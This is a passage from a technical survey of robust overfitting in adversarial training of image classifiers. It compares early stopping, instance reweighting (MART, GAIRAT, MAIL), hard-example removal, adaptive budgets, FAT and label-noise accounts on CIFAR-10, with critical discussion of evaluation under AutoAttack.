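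$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(a+h)+\Phi(a-h)\big], \qquad h=b\sqrt{1+(n/m)^2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $a$ is $\eta$ without an attack and $\eta-\varepsilon$ with one. If $b$ is zero, $h$ is zero too, and the hard examples have no effect on the normal ones. Since the two classes are mirror images of each other, zero is also the best value for $b$.

Even with a bias, the effect is tiny. With 45,000 normal and 5,000 hard examples, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, adding the hard examples lowers robust accuracy on normal ones by about 0.006 percentage points. With $b = 1$, the drop is about 0.1 points. In the experiment, training on the hard images lowered robust accuracy by 2.7 points. Hard test images are unlikely to account for the difference. If they behave like the 5,000 that Lee and colleagues left out, a network trained without hard images already gets them all wrong under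 attack, so its accuracy on them cannot fall further.

The model also gives the wrong result for the leave-out test. A classifier that never trained on hard examples would give the memorisation feature no weight, so its predictions would depend only on the bias and be right about half the time, not 0% of the time. The model is a clear statement of the idea, but the experiments are much better evidence for it.

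### Evidence that small losses do the harm

Yu and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They noticed that with small perturbation budgets, where robust overfitting does not occur, most perturbed training images have a small loss. With large budgets, the losses are spread much more widely. Either the large-loss or the small-loss images could therefore be responsible for overfitting. They tested both possibilities by removing images according to their current loss while training a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

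The network still clearly overfitted when training excluded large-loss images from about epoch 100 onward. It no longer overfitted when training excluded small-loss images from the start. Most of the harm came from images whose loss became small after the first learning-rate cut, rather than from those whose loss was already small before it. The main results were similar on other datasets and architectures.

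Yu and colleagues suggest that as the network becomes more robust, the attack becomes too weak to make some images difficult for it, and that training on these perturbed images makes the network worse.

The two removals are not a fair comparison, though, because Yu and colleagues removed small-loss images from the beginning but large-loss images only after half the run, to keep training stable. Removing an image whenever its loss falls below a threshold also keeps the network from fitting any image very closely, whether it was easy or hard to begin with. It therefore works rather like early stopping applied to each image separately.

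### Minimum-loss training

Simply dropping the small-loss images would waste data. Yu and colleagues instead keep them and raise their loss, in a method called minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT). For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Run PGD on the images and compute each loss.
2. Leave the loss unchanged for images at or above a threshold, which is 1.5 on CIFAR-10.
3. Raise the loss of the other images.
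4. Average all the losses and update the parameters.

At the threshold loss of 1.5, the network gives the true class a probability of 22%. "Small-loss" images therefore include nearly everything the network classifies correctly and some images it gets wrong. On CIFAR-100 the threshold is 4.0, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%.

Yu and colleagues tried two ways of raising the loss. *Loss scaling* multiplies each loss below the threshold by the factor that brings it up to the threshold, which multiplies the gradient by the same factor. If the network gives the true class 90%, the loss is 0.105 and the factor is about 14. The size of the gradient on the true class's logit then rises from 0.10 to 1.42, whereas in normal training it can't exceed 1, even for a failed image. Yu and colleagues intend these oversized steps to stop the network from settling on a close fit, but each step still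 pushes the network towards more confidence in the true class.

*Weight perturbation* shifts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the total loss on the small-loss images, then computes the loss on those images with the shifted parameters. The network therefore has to do well on these images even when its parameters are slightly off.

The results for the PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show how different the two versions are:

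| Method | 20-step PGD, best → end | AutoAttack, best → end |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.29% → 44.43% | 47.99% → 42.08% |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90% → 56.87% | 28.12% → 26.93% |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48% → 57.65% | 50.70% → 50.32% |

Under PGD, loss scaling seems to cure overfitting and add more than four points at the best checkpoint, but under AutoAttack the same network is about 20 points worse than PGD-AT. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a known sensitivity to attacks that rescale the logits, and say they designed this version only to check the cause of overfitting. However, the PGD curve can also be flat because the network makes PGD ineffective, so this version is poor evidence about the cause.

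Weight perturbation is better evidence, because the gain holds under AutoAttack. With a WideResNet-34-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.65% at the best checkpoint and 54.56% at the end, compared with 52.13% and 46.09% for PGD-AT. Lowering the small losses further, instead of raising them, made robustness worse. But the technique comes from an earlier method that perturbs parameters to raise the loss on all images, so some of the gain may not come from selecting images with small losses.

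### Can both accounts be right?

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups classify the same image. Suppose a blurry photograph of a frog has a loss of 3.0 at epoch 95 and 0.4 at epoch 150. Lee and colleagues would call it hard at both points because they judge it by its record over many epochs. Yu and colleagues would call it a large-loss image at epoch 95 and a small-loss image at epoch 150. They found that most of the harm came from images whose loss became small after the cut, as this one's did. Both sets of findings fit the idea that hard images do harm once the network has fitted them.

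The experiments by Liu and colleagues support this combination. A network trained on only the 10,000 easiest images did not overfit, although such images reach a small loss sooner than any others. A small loss is therefore not enough to do harm, and it seems to matter which images have it and how the network reached it.

The hardest images cannot account for all of the overfitting. Most of them still have a large loss around epoch 100, yet removing the large-loss images at that point did not end it. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the PGD-AT network had 51.80% robust accuracy in the main comparison and 46.07% at the end of the random-label experiment, a fall of about 5.7 points. Leaving out the 5,000 hardest images raised the final figure to 48.81%, which recovers only about half of the fall. That share is approximate because the fall is measured across separate experiments, but a good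 part of the overfitting must come from other images. Images of middling difficulty are the obvious candidates, since many of them also reach a small loss only after about epoch 100.

The explanations conflict as well. Lee and colleagues attribute the overfitting to hard images, which the network memorises because they contain nothing it can use robustly. Yu and colleagues think the attack has become too weak for the images concerned. One experiment could help distinguish them. A researcher would rank the training images by their difficulty up to epoch 90, then continue from that checkpoint in two runs. One run would skip any image from the harder half whenever its loss fell below 1.5, and the other would do the same for the easier half, with equal numbers of images skipped. If only the first run stopped overfitting, memorisation of hard images would be the better explanation. If both helped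 equally, difficulty would matter less than how closely the network fits its data.

### What to monitor and when to stop

Early stopping works whichever explanation is right. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, measured robust error on them during training and kept the checkpoint with the lowest error. That checkpoint had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint chosen using the test set itself.

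They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting. At the end of training, robust error was 55.2% with a stronger penalty on large parameters, 49.1% with blended pairs of training images and 48.8% with random patches cut out of the images. All three were worse than stopping early. Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images gave a clear improvement, lowering the error to 40.2%. Early stopping can also change the ranking of methods. With the same architecture and attack, the best PGD-AT checkpoint had a robust error of 42.3%, slightly lower than the 43.4% reported in the TRADES paper for its own method.

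For a developer, the evidence supports the following routine:

1. **Hold out images before training.** With 1,000 images and an error near 47%, chance alone produces a standard error of about 1.6 points. A one-point difference between neighbouring checkpoints means little, but a rise of eight points is unmistakable.
2. **Attack the held-out images after every epoch.** Accuracy on the training set cannot reveal robust overfitting, and clean test accuracy often improves while it happens.
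3. **Save checkpoints often after the first learning-rate cut.** On CIFAR-10, the best one usually comes within a few epochs. If the rate is low from the start, as on SVHN, the best checkpoint may come before any cut.
4. **Record robust accuracy separately for the hardest tenth of the training images.** If it climbs while held-out robust accuracy falls, the network is probably memorising them.
5. **Test the chosen checkpoint with AutoAttack.** The PGD curve for loss scaling looked excellent throughout training.

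Exactly when the learning rate is cut matters little. Rice and colleagues moved the cut to several points between epochs 60 and 100, and the best robust error stayed between 46.7% and 47.4%. The learning rate after the cut mattered more. The best robust error was 46.0% with a rate of 0.006 and 49.3% with a rate of 0.05.

Stopping early leaves many of the hardest training images misclassified. Judging by the leave-out test, the network would have gained little by fitting them, because what it learns from them does little to help it classify new images under attack.

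## Changing how much failed examples count

Early stopping treats all training images alike and ends the run before the network fits the hardest ones. A developer can instead keep training and change how much each image counts. Adversarial training with weights minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of image $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the perturbation that the attack found for it. PGD-AT gives every image a weight of 1 and the same budget. For failed images, a developer can raise the weight, lower it, set it to zero, or keep it and make the attack gentler. Most of these changes cost little, because they use numbers that training computes anyway.

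Researchers have tried all four. Some raise the weight of failed images because they think these images show where the decision boundary is wrong, while others lower it because they think a network can fit such images only by memorising them.

### MART: more weight on images misclassified before the attack

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, start from the definition of an adversarial example. Strictly, only an image that the network classifies correctly can have one, since otherwise the attack has no correct answer to overturn. PGD-AT ignores this difference. Their method, MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), takes it into account with the loss

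$$-\log p_y(x') \;-\; \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\Big) \;+\; \lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

Here $x$ is the unperturbed image, $x'$ its perturbed version and $p_k$ the probability that the network gives class $k$. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second grows as the network gives a wrong class a higher probability. In the third, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predictions for $x$ and $x'$ differ, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The factor $1-p_y(x)$ makes this term count more for images that the network gets wrong before the attack. For an image of a cat, the factor is 0.05 if the network gives "cat" a probability of 95%, and 0.9 if it gives "cat" 10%.

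MART gives failed images less extra weight than this suggests. Suppose the network gives a perturbed cat 10% for cat, 85% for dog and 5% for ship. The second term raises the gradient on the cat logit from 0.90 to 1.47. For a perturbed cat with 80%, 15% and 5%, it raises the gradient from 0.20 to 0.34. The failed image's gradient is therefore 4.3 times the successful one's, compared with 4.5 times under plain cross-entropy. The third term gives failed images more weight, but like the TRADES penalty it does not use the label.

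The evidence for MART is mixed. In *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times with each of several methods. MART had higher accuracy than PGD-AT under AutoAttack (48.40% against 44.90%) but lower clean accuracy (82.28% against 84.86%). In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, however, the two methods were level under AutoAttack, and MART's clean accuracy was five points lower. TRADES, which has a similar KL term without the extra factor, was close to MART in the first comparison (48.10%) and slightly ahead of it in the second. So when MART does improve on PGD-AT, most of the gain could come from the KL term rather than the weighting.

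### GAIRAT: weighting by the number of steps to failure

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, weight the loss for each perturbed image directly. They argue that adversarial training needs more capacity than even large networks have, because a network must give the same answer throughout a region around every image. After 100 epochs, their networks still misclassified some perturbed training images, although ordinary training can fit the unperturbed ones completely. They conclude that a network should use its limited capacity for images close to the decision boundary.

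They also blame easy images for robust overfitting. After the first cut in the learning rate, the model classifies more and more training images correctly under attack, and they think this growing majority outweighs the few that still fail. Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues studied the same stage of training and blamed the hard images instead.

GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting the PGD steps that it survives, written $\kappa$. If the attack takes $K$ steps, the weight is

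$$w = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}.$$

With $K = 10$ and $\lambda = 0$, an image that fails after two steps has a weight of 0.998, one that fails after five has 0.5, and one that survives all ten has 0.00005. GAIRAT then rescales the weights within each batch. It gives all images equal weight until the first cut in the learning rate, because distances to the boundary are not very informative while the network still classifies poorly.

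An image that the network misclassifies before the attack has $\kappa = 0$ and receives the largest weight. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mention that images far on the wrong side of the boundary might be outliers that a developer could discard, but they do not try to identify them.

In the first results, with a WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 51.96% to 57.81% at the best checkpoint and from 46.73% to 53.76% at the end of training. Clean accuracy fell by about one point. Under an attack with five random starts of 40 steps each, accuracy at the best checkpoint rose from 51.28% to 55.61%.

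### How a rescaled attack undid the result

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, made one small change to PGD. While searching for a perturbation, they multiplied the network's logits by 10 before the softmax. This changes the gradients that the attack follows but not the network's answer, since the highest logit stays the highest. These are the accuracies for a WideResNet-32-10 at the end of training:

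| Training | 20-step PGD, usual logits | 20-step PGD, logits × 10 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.73% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 43.89% |

An attacker can choose whichever version works better, so the last column is the fair comparison. There, GAIRAT goes from seven points ahead of PGD-AT to nearly three points behind. With five random starts and 40 steps each, the corresponding lowest accuracies are 46.08% for PGD-AT and 43.27% for GAIRAT. Running ordinary PGD for longer would not have exposed the problem, because even 200 small steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy.

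Hitaj and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are a poor guide for the attack but the network is no harder to fool. Rescaling the logits can help the attack. Suppose the true class has a logit of 1.0, its closest rival has 0.8 and the other eight classes have 0. The rival then has only 22% of the probability that goes to wrong classes, so PGD mostly pushes the image toward the eight classes that are unlikely to overtake the true one. After the logits are multiplied by 10, the rival has 99.7% of that probability, and PGD pushes almost entirely toward the rival. GAIRAT puts almost no weight on images that survive the attack, so training does little to separate their logits. This would explain the result, although Hitaj and colleagues do not report the size of the logits.

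GAIRAT does even worse under AutoAttack. In the comparison by Qizhou Wang and colleagues, its accuracy was 33.35% with a ResNet-18 and 40.30% with a WideResNet-32-10, against 44.90% and 48.46% for PGD-AT. Dong and colleagues, as noted earlier, found much the same with their own network. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues concede that GAIRAT defends well against PGD but not equally well against every attack. Loss scaling in minimum-loss training showed a similar pattern, looking strong under PGD but collapsing under AutoAttack.

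Liu and colleagues take GAIRAT's failure as support for their view that networks should avoid fitting hard images. This support is weaker than it looks because GAIRAT raises the weight of failed images and also reduces the weight of surviving images to almost nothing, which may be harmful by itself. When Lee and colleagues removed the 10,000 easiest training images, robust accuracy fell from 51.80% to 49.71%.

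### MAIL: weighting by probability margin

Qizhou Wang and colleagues blamed GAIRAT's problems on the step count, which depends on the path the attack happens to take. One image survived 50 steps of ordinary PGD, but a version with better step sizes and momentum broke it at about the fifteenth step. The count also has only a few possible values, so an image that survives all ten steps may be very safe or may have only just survived.

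Their method, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), uses the probability margin of the perturbed image:

$$\mathrm{PM} = p_y(x') - \max_{k\neq y} p_k(x'), \qquad w = \sigma\big(-\gamma(\mathrm{PM}-\beta)\big)$$

The margin runs from −1, when the network assigns all probability to a wrong class, to 1, when it assigns all probability to the right one. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns a low margin into a high weight, $\beta$ sets the margin at which the weight is 0.5, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply the weight changes around that point. As in GAIRAT, the weights apply from the first cut in the learning rate.

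The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 are averages over five runs. Those for MAIL-MART come from a separate comparison in the same work.

| Method | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack | Gap between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 84.86% | 48.91% | 44.90% | 4.0 |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 33.35% | 21.5 |
| MAIL with PGD-AT | 84.52% | 55.25% | 44.22% | 11.0 |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 48.10% | 4.6 |
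| MAIL with TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 50.60% | 3.1 |
| MART | 82.28% | 53.50% | 48.40% | 5.1 |
| MAIL with MART | 84.12% | 53.65% | 47.20% | 6.5 |

MAIL avoids GAIRAT's collapse, but adding it to PGD-AT still raises accuracy under PGD by more than six points while slightly lowering it under AutoAttack. Adding it to MART also lowers accuracy under AutoAttack. Of the three combinations, only the one with TRADES improves accuracy under AutoAttack, by 2.5 points.

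Two differences could explain why TRADES benefits. First, its weights change less steeply with the margin. With PGD-AT, the settings are $\gamma = 10$ and $\beta = -0.5$, so an image on the boundary has a weight of 0.007 and one with a margin of −0.8 has a weight of 0.95. Nearly all the weight goes to images that the network gets confidently wrong. With TRADES, the settings are $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 0$, which give the same two images weights of 0.5 and 0.83. Second, MAIL applies the weights in TRADES only to the penalty on the difference between clean and perturbed predictions. Every image keeps its full ordinary loss, so easy images still contribute to training.

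Clean accuracy also fell by 2.2 points. TRADES can already exchange clean accuracy for robustness through the weight of its penalty, so a fair test would adjust that weight until plain TRADES had the same clean accuracy as MAIL. With the larger WideResNet-32-10, MAIL raised TRADES's accuracy under AutoAttack only from 53.40% to 53.90% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.36% to 84.00%.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness* describes another variant of TRADES that puts a stronger penalty on less robust images. The paper derives this penalty from an upper bound on the boundary risk, the chance that an attack can change the answer for an image that the network classifies correctly.

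### Less weight on failed images

Liu and colleagues do the reverse of GAIRAT and give each image a weight proportional to the probability of its true class under attack:

$$w_i \propto p_{y_i}(x_i')$$

Before the weights are rescaled, the gradient on an image's true-class logit now has size $p(1-p)$ instead of $1-p$, where $p$ is the true-class probability. This size is 0.01 at a probability of 1%, peaks at 0.25 at 50%, and falls to 0.09 at 90%. Images near the decision boundary therefore have the most influence, and images the model gets badly wrong have almost none. If the trainer treats the weight as a constant when computing gradients, the rule has the same effect as minimising $1-p$, which, unlike cross-entropy, can never exceed 1.

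Liu and colleagues tested the rule in a fast form of adversarial training that stores each image's perturbation and starts from it in the next epoch, so that a single attack step is enough. After 38 epochs, a WideResNet-34 had 46.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.48% without the weights, for essentially the same amount of computation. The 44.48% comes from RobustBench rather than a new run, so small differences in training could account for some of the 1.7-point gain. Both figures are also well below the 52.13% that Yu and colleagues report for full PGD-AT with a WideResNet-34-10. The result shows that lower weights can help a fast method, but not how much they would improve a stronger one.

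A second experiment started with networks that had already had adversarial training and trained them a little longer on additional images. Here Liu and colleagues combined the weights with a penalty on differences between clean and perturbed predictions:

| Network and dataset | Extra training | Ordinary adversarial training | With weights and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 1 epoch | 54.11% | 54.69% |
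| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 5 epochs | 55.49% | 56.99% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 1 epoch | 70.81% | 72.53% |

All of these are accuracies under AutoAttack. The combination helped each time, but the penalty may have done most of the work.

Whatever the formula, if an example's weight is lowered based only on the network's current probability for its label, a mislabelled photograph and a clear photograph of a rare kind of cat get the same treatment. Once either has a low probability, its weight is also low, which makes the probability less likely to rise again.

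Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, shift the balance by adding something to successful images instead of taking something away from failed ones. They reward the network for widening the gaps between the probability of the true class and those of the other classes:

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k (p_k - p_y)^2}{C-1}}$$

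where $C$ is the number of classes. On a failed image, this reward could backfire. If the network gives a cat 10%, a dog 85% and a ship 5%, $M$ is 0.53. Lowering the cat to 5% and the ship to 0%, with the dog at 95%, raises $M$ to 0.64. They therefore apply the reward only to perturbed images that the network gets right and leave the loss on failed ones unchanged. They report better robustness under AutoAttack for both PGD-AT and TRADES.

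### One batch under five rules

Suppose a batch has three perturbed images. The network gives the easy one a probability of 85% for its true class and 10% for the closest rival, and still classifies it correctly after all ten PGD steps. The second image is near the decision boundary, with 45% for its true class and 50% for the closest rival, and it fails after five steps. The third has 5% for its true class and 85% for the closest rival. The network misclassifies it even before the attack, and it has failed at every epoch so far in this run.

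GAIRAT, with $\lambda = 0$, gives the three images raw weights of about 0, 0.5 and 1. To bring the average weight to 1, the trainer divides each by their sum of 1.5 and multiplies by 3, which gives 0, 1 and 2. The rule from Liu and colleagues gives raw weights of 0.85, 0.45 and 0.05, which sum to 1.35, so the final weights are 1.89, 1.00 and 0.11.

To find how strongly each image pulls on its true-class logit, multiply its weight by one minus the true-class probability. For the always-failed image, this gives 2 × 0.95 = 1.90 under GAIRAT and 0.11 × 0.95 = 0.11 under the rule from Liu and colleagues. The table shows each image's share of the total pull:

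| Rule | Final weights: easy, near, always failed | Share of pull: easy | Near the boundary | Always failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1 | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| GAIRAT | 0.00, 1.00, 2.00 | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| MAIL with PGD-AT | 0.00, 0.03, 2.97 | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Weight by true-class probability | 1.89, 1.00, 0.11 | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Always-failed image removed | 1.50, 1.50, 0 | 21% | 79% | 0% |

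GAIRAT and MAIL here reduce the influence of the image nearest the decision boundary, although both are designed to emphasise such images. Both rules give the highest weight to the worst failures, so the always-failed image dominates. Lowering that image's weight leaves the image near the boundary with more influence than either rule does.

These shares assume a batch with one image of each kind. If nearly all the images in a real batch were easy, the always-failed image would have a smaller share under equal weights, and GAIRAT's rescaling would increase its weight much more.

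### No weight: removing the hardest images

Removal is the simplest treatment to describe. Using accumulated 0-1 loss to measure difficulty, Lee and colleagues left out 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images:

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

When the hardest images are left out of training, the network correctly classifies about 156 more of the 10,000 test images under attack, but about 249 fewer without an attack. The loss of clean accuracy shows that the network can learn something from the hardest images that helps it classify unperturbed photographs, even if that does not help under attack.

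The right number to remove is hard to find. Robust accuracy improved as Lee and colleagues removed up to about 20% of the images, then declined as they removed more. The turning point changed with the perturbation budget, and the benefit shrank at smaller budgets, so a cut-off chosen at 8/255 may not suit 4/255. Lee and colleagues call the search for the best threshold intractable, so they switched to softer labels, which keep every image in the training set. Removal also requires the developer to train a network first to rank the images by difficulty, and the ranking changes too much between runs to set an exact cut-off.

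### Smaller budgets for individual images

A developer can also keep every image at full weight but attack the difficult ones more weakly, for example by giving each image its own perturbation budget.

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) ties the size of each perturbation to the image's current distance from the decision boundary, or margin. An image that the network classifies correctly by a large margin gets a large perturbation. *A3T* (2022) points out that an image the network already misclassifies has the lowest possible margin, so MMA trains on it almost unperturbed.

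*A3T* attributes an example's misclassification to neighbours from another class that keep the network from fitting it. For such an example, it looks for perturbations that lower the loss, so that the example has less effect on the decision boundary. PGD instead raises the loss, moving the image deeper into the wrong class.

Instance-adaptive training raises the perturbation budget of an image that withstands a slightly stronger attack and lowers the budget of one that fails. Liu and colleagues found that the resulting budgets correlated strongly with difficulty, with the hardest images getting the smallest budgets. They think this is why the method reduces robust overfitting, since the network never has to fit the hardest perturbed images.

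Individual budgets are most justified when a perturbation within 8/255 changes what a picture shows. But these methods set the budget by what the network can withstand, not by what people see, so a clear photograph also gets a small budget if a small network has trouble classifying it. At test time the attacker still has the full 8/255, so training has dropped a requirement that the network could perhaps have met.

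### Attacks that stop early

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) keeps the same budget for every image but ends the attack soon after it succeeds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, observed that PGD often succeeds after a few steps and that the remaining steps push the image far into another class. Perturbed images from different classes then end up mixed together, a problem they call cross-over mixture. In a small network trained on two classes, the classes were badly mixed in the outputs of an intermediate layer after 20 PGD steps, but not when the attack stopped at the first error.

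In place of the perturbation with the highest loss, FAT looks for the one with the lowest loss that still fools the network by a set amount $\rho$:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} L(\tilde{x},y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\tilde{x},y) - \min_k L(\tilde{x},k) \ge \rho$$

The reasoning is that a misclassified image counts as one error, however badly the network misclassifies it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues prove that the loss on these milder examples, together with the loss on unperturbed images, still gives an upper bound on the rate of errors under attack. In practice they approximate the search with an altered PGD:

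1. Start from the unperturbed image, with at most $K$ steps and an allowance of $\tau$ extra steps.
2. Before each step, check the network's answer.
3. If the answer is right, take the step.
4. If it is wrong and some of the allowance is left, use up one extra step and take it.
5. If it is wrong and the allowance is gone, stop.

Setting $\tau = K$ gives ordinary PGD, while $\tau = 0$ stops the attack at the first error. Suppose the network first misclassifies a cat image after three steps, when it gives "cat" a probability of 46%, and that ten steps would have lowered this to 8%. Stopping early reduces the loss from 2.53 to 0.78 and the size of the gradient on the cat logit from 0.92 to 0.54, so it also acts like a lower weight on the example. As the network improves, the attack needs more steps to succeed, and training automatically gets harder.

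If the network misclassifies an image before the attack, FAT with $\tau = 0$ trains on the unperturbed image with its original label. That may be sensible if the perturbation is the problem, but a wrong label still has a large effect on the parameters.

FAT mainly improves clean accuracy. In a ResNet-18 comparison by Qizhou Wang and colleagues, FAT reached 87.97% clean accuracy and 43.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, while PGD-AT reached 84.86% and 44.90%. On WideResNet-32-10, FAT's clean accuracy was 1.9 points higher than PGD-AT's and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.0 point lower. Removing the hardest images has the opposite effect, so a developer must decide which accuracy matters more before choosing between these treatments.

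Weak attacks make FAT look better than it is. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that at the best checkpoint, FAT was 0.7 points behind PGD-AT under 20-step PGD but 5.1 points behind under the attack with five random starts. By the end of training, when PGD-AT had overfitted, the gap under the five-start attack was 0.3 points. Zhang, Xu and colleagues' conclusion that robustness need not reduce clean accuracy is too strong, because FAT recovers only about three of the roughly ten points of clean accuracy that a ResNet-18 usually loses in adversarial training.

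### Perturbing only part of each batch

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, decide which images to attack at all. Their main aim is to save computation, since PGD is the most expensive part of training. They draw a quarter of each batch at random, with the chance of selection proportional to

$$\frac{1}{|\text{margin}| + \epsilon}$$

where the margin is the difference in logits on the unperturbed image and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, not the perturbation budget. The training loss is the average over the perturbed quarter plus a weighted average over the whole unperturbed batch.

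Because the formula ignores the sign of the margin, a confidently wrong image is as unlikely to be selected for attack as a confidently right one. For three images with margins of 4, 0.2 and −3, the chances of being selected on the first draw are about 4%, 90% and 6%. Unlike GAIRAT and MAIL, this rule concentrates on images near the boundary, and it usually trains on the worst failures without attacking them.

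On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues report these results for a ResNet-18:

| Images perturbed | Clean accuracy | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.27% | 11.55% |
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| A random quarter | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| A quarter selected by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |

Selecting images by margin did much better than selecting them at random, and also beat attacking every image. Selecting images whose gradients agreed with the batch's average gradient reached only 32.19% under PGD.

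The size of the reported benefit is doubtful. PGD-AT scores about 50% under PGD in most other work with the same architecture, so 38.02% is a weak baseline. The attack also seems weak, because an ordinary network kept 11.55% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, which usually fools such networks on practically every image. Ye and colleagues name AutoAttack among their tests but report no results for it. After GAIRAT, a method that changes which images count needs that test before anyone relies on it. Training time also fell by less than they describe, from 255.62 minutes to 198.53, which is a 22% reduction and not close to half.

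### When each choice is defensible

Treatment should depend on why the example fails. If people reject the label of the unperturbed image, the developer should correct the label or remove the image. Giving the image more weight would only make the model learn the mistake faster, and with a gentler attack the model would still learn it, but more slowly. Removing images after inspecting each one is also much safer than removing the hardest 20%, many of which could still be useful.

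If the label fits the original photograph but not its attacked version, it makes sense to give that image a smaller budget. Ideally, people would judge how large each budget should be, but asking them about 50,000 images at every budget is impractical. Researchers can instead show people a sample of the images to which instance-adaptive training gives the smallest budgets. If people still recognise most of them at 8/255, the method is shrinking the budgets because the network fails on these images, even though their labels still fit.

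Lower weights for failed examples suit long training runs in which the developer cannot check individual images. They limit the damage from wrong labels and memorisation, and they don't require a hard cut-off. They are less useful with early stopping, which already has much the same effect. They can also keep a larger network from learning some images that it might otherwise have learned properly.

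FAT is reasonable when clean accuracy matters more than the last percentage point of robustness, and selective perturbation is reasonable when compute is limited, provided that the result holds under AutoAttack.

Giving failed examples more weight has the weakest support. It is defensible when the images are clearly labelled and near the decision boundary, the weights are mild, and every image keeps its full ordinary loss, as in MAIL with TRADES. Giving the most weight to the most confident errors is hard to justify, because those images are the most likely to have wrong labels or no usable robust features. Before adopting any rule that increases the weight of failed examples, a developer should compare it with equal weights under AutoAttack and under PGD with rescaled logits.

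Every treatment that reduces the influence of hard images can also harm some classes more than others. Hard CIFAR-10 images are more often animals than vehicles, so removing them or lowering their weight most reduces the influence of the classes that are already hardest. Average robust accuracy could rise by 1.6 points while accuracy on cats falls, which would be visible only in per-class results.

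## Changing the labels of failed examples

A lower weight makes a network fit a failed image more slowly, but the target is still a probability of 100% for the original class. A developer can instead change the target, for example to 70% cat and 30% dog. The loss is then lowest when the network gives exactly those probabilities. The gradient on the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - t_k$, where $p_k$ is the network's probability for that class and $t_k$ is the label's. Training therefore raises the "cat" logit while the network's probability for "cat" is below 70%, and lowers it when the probability is above 70%.

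### Why the original label may be wrong

PGD lowers the probability of an image's true class, but PGD-AT still trains on the altered image with its original label. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that this amounts to training on partly wrong labels. They assume that every picture has a true distribution over the classes. Suppose an attack turns a hundred clear photographs of cats into pictures whose true distribution is 90% cat and 10% other classes. If they all keep the label "cat", about ten of the labels are wrong, even though "cat" is still the most likely class for each picture.

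Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the share of wrong labels in a perturbed training set:

$$p_e \;\ge\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,(1-q)\,\frac{\sigma_m}{L} \;-\; \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\sigma_M \;-\; c_N$$

Here $q$ is the average true probability of the original label before the attack, and $L$ is an upper limit on how fast that probability changes with the image. $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the probability within the budget. The last term, $c_N$, is a sampling error of about 0.6 percentage points for 50,000 images at 95% confidence. For small budgets, the bound grows with the budget and with the ambiguity of the original images, which fits the finding that robust overfitting disappears when the budget is small or the images are easy.

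The bound gives no number for CIFAR-10 because nobody knows the constants. It also proves less than the cat example suggests. If every original image had a completely certain label, $q$ would be 1 and the right-hand side would be negative, so the theorem would not guarantee that any labels are wrong. The theorem applies best to images that were ambiguous before the attack.

The theorem first assumes an attack on a perfect classifier, whose probabilities are the true ones. For a real network, Dong and colleagues also prove that adversarial training brings the network's probabilities close to the true ones near most training images, within an error that depends on how densely the images cover the input space. This step is hard to accept for a network that fails on half its test images, because PGD can completely change such a network's answer on an image that people still see as a cat. Some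 labels become wrong, but far fewer than the network's predictions would suggest. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, only 28% of the images the network got wrong no longer fitted their labels.

### Evidence that wrong labels cause overfitting

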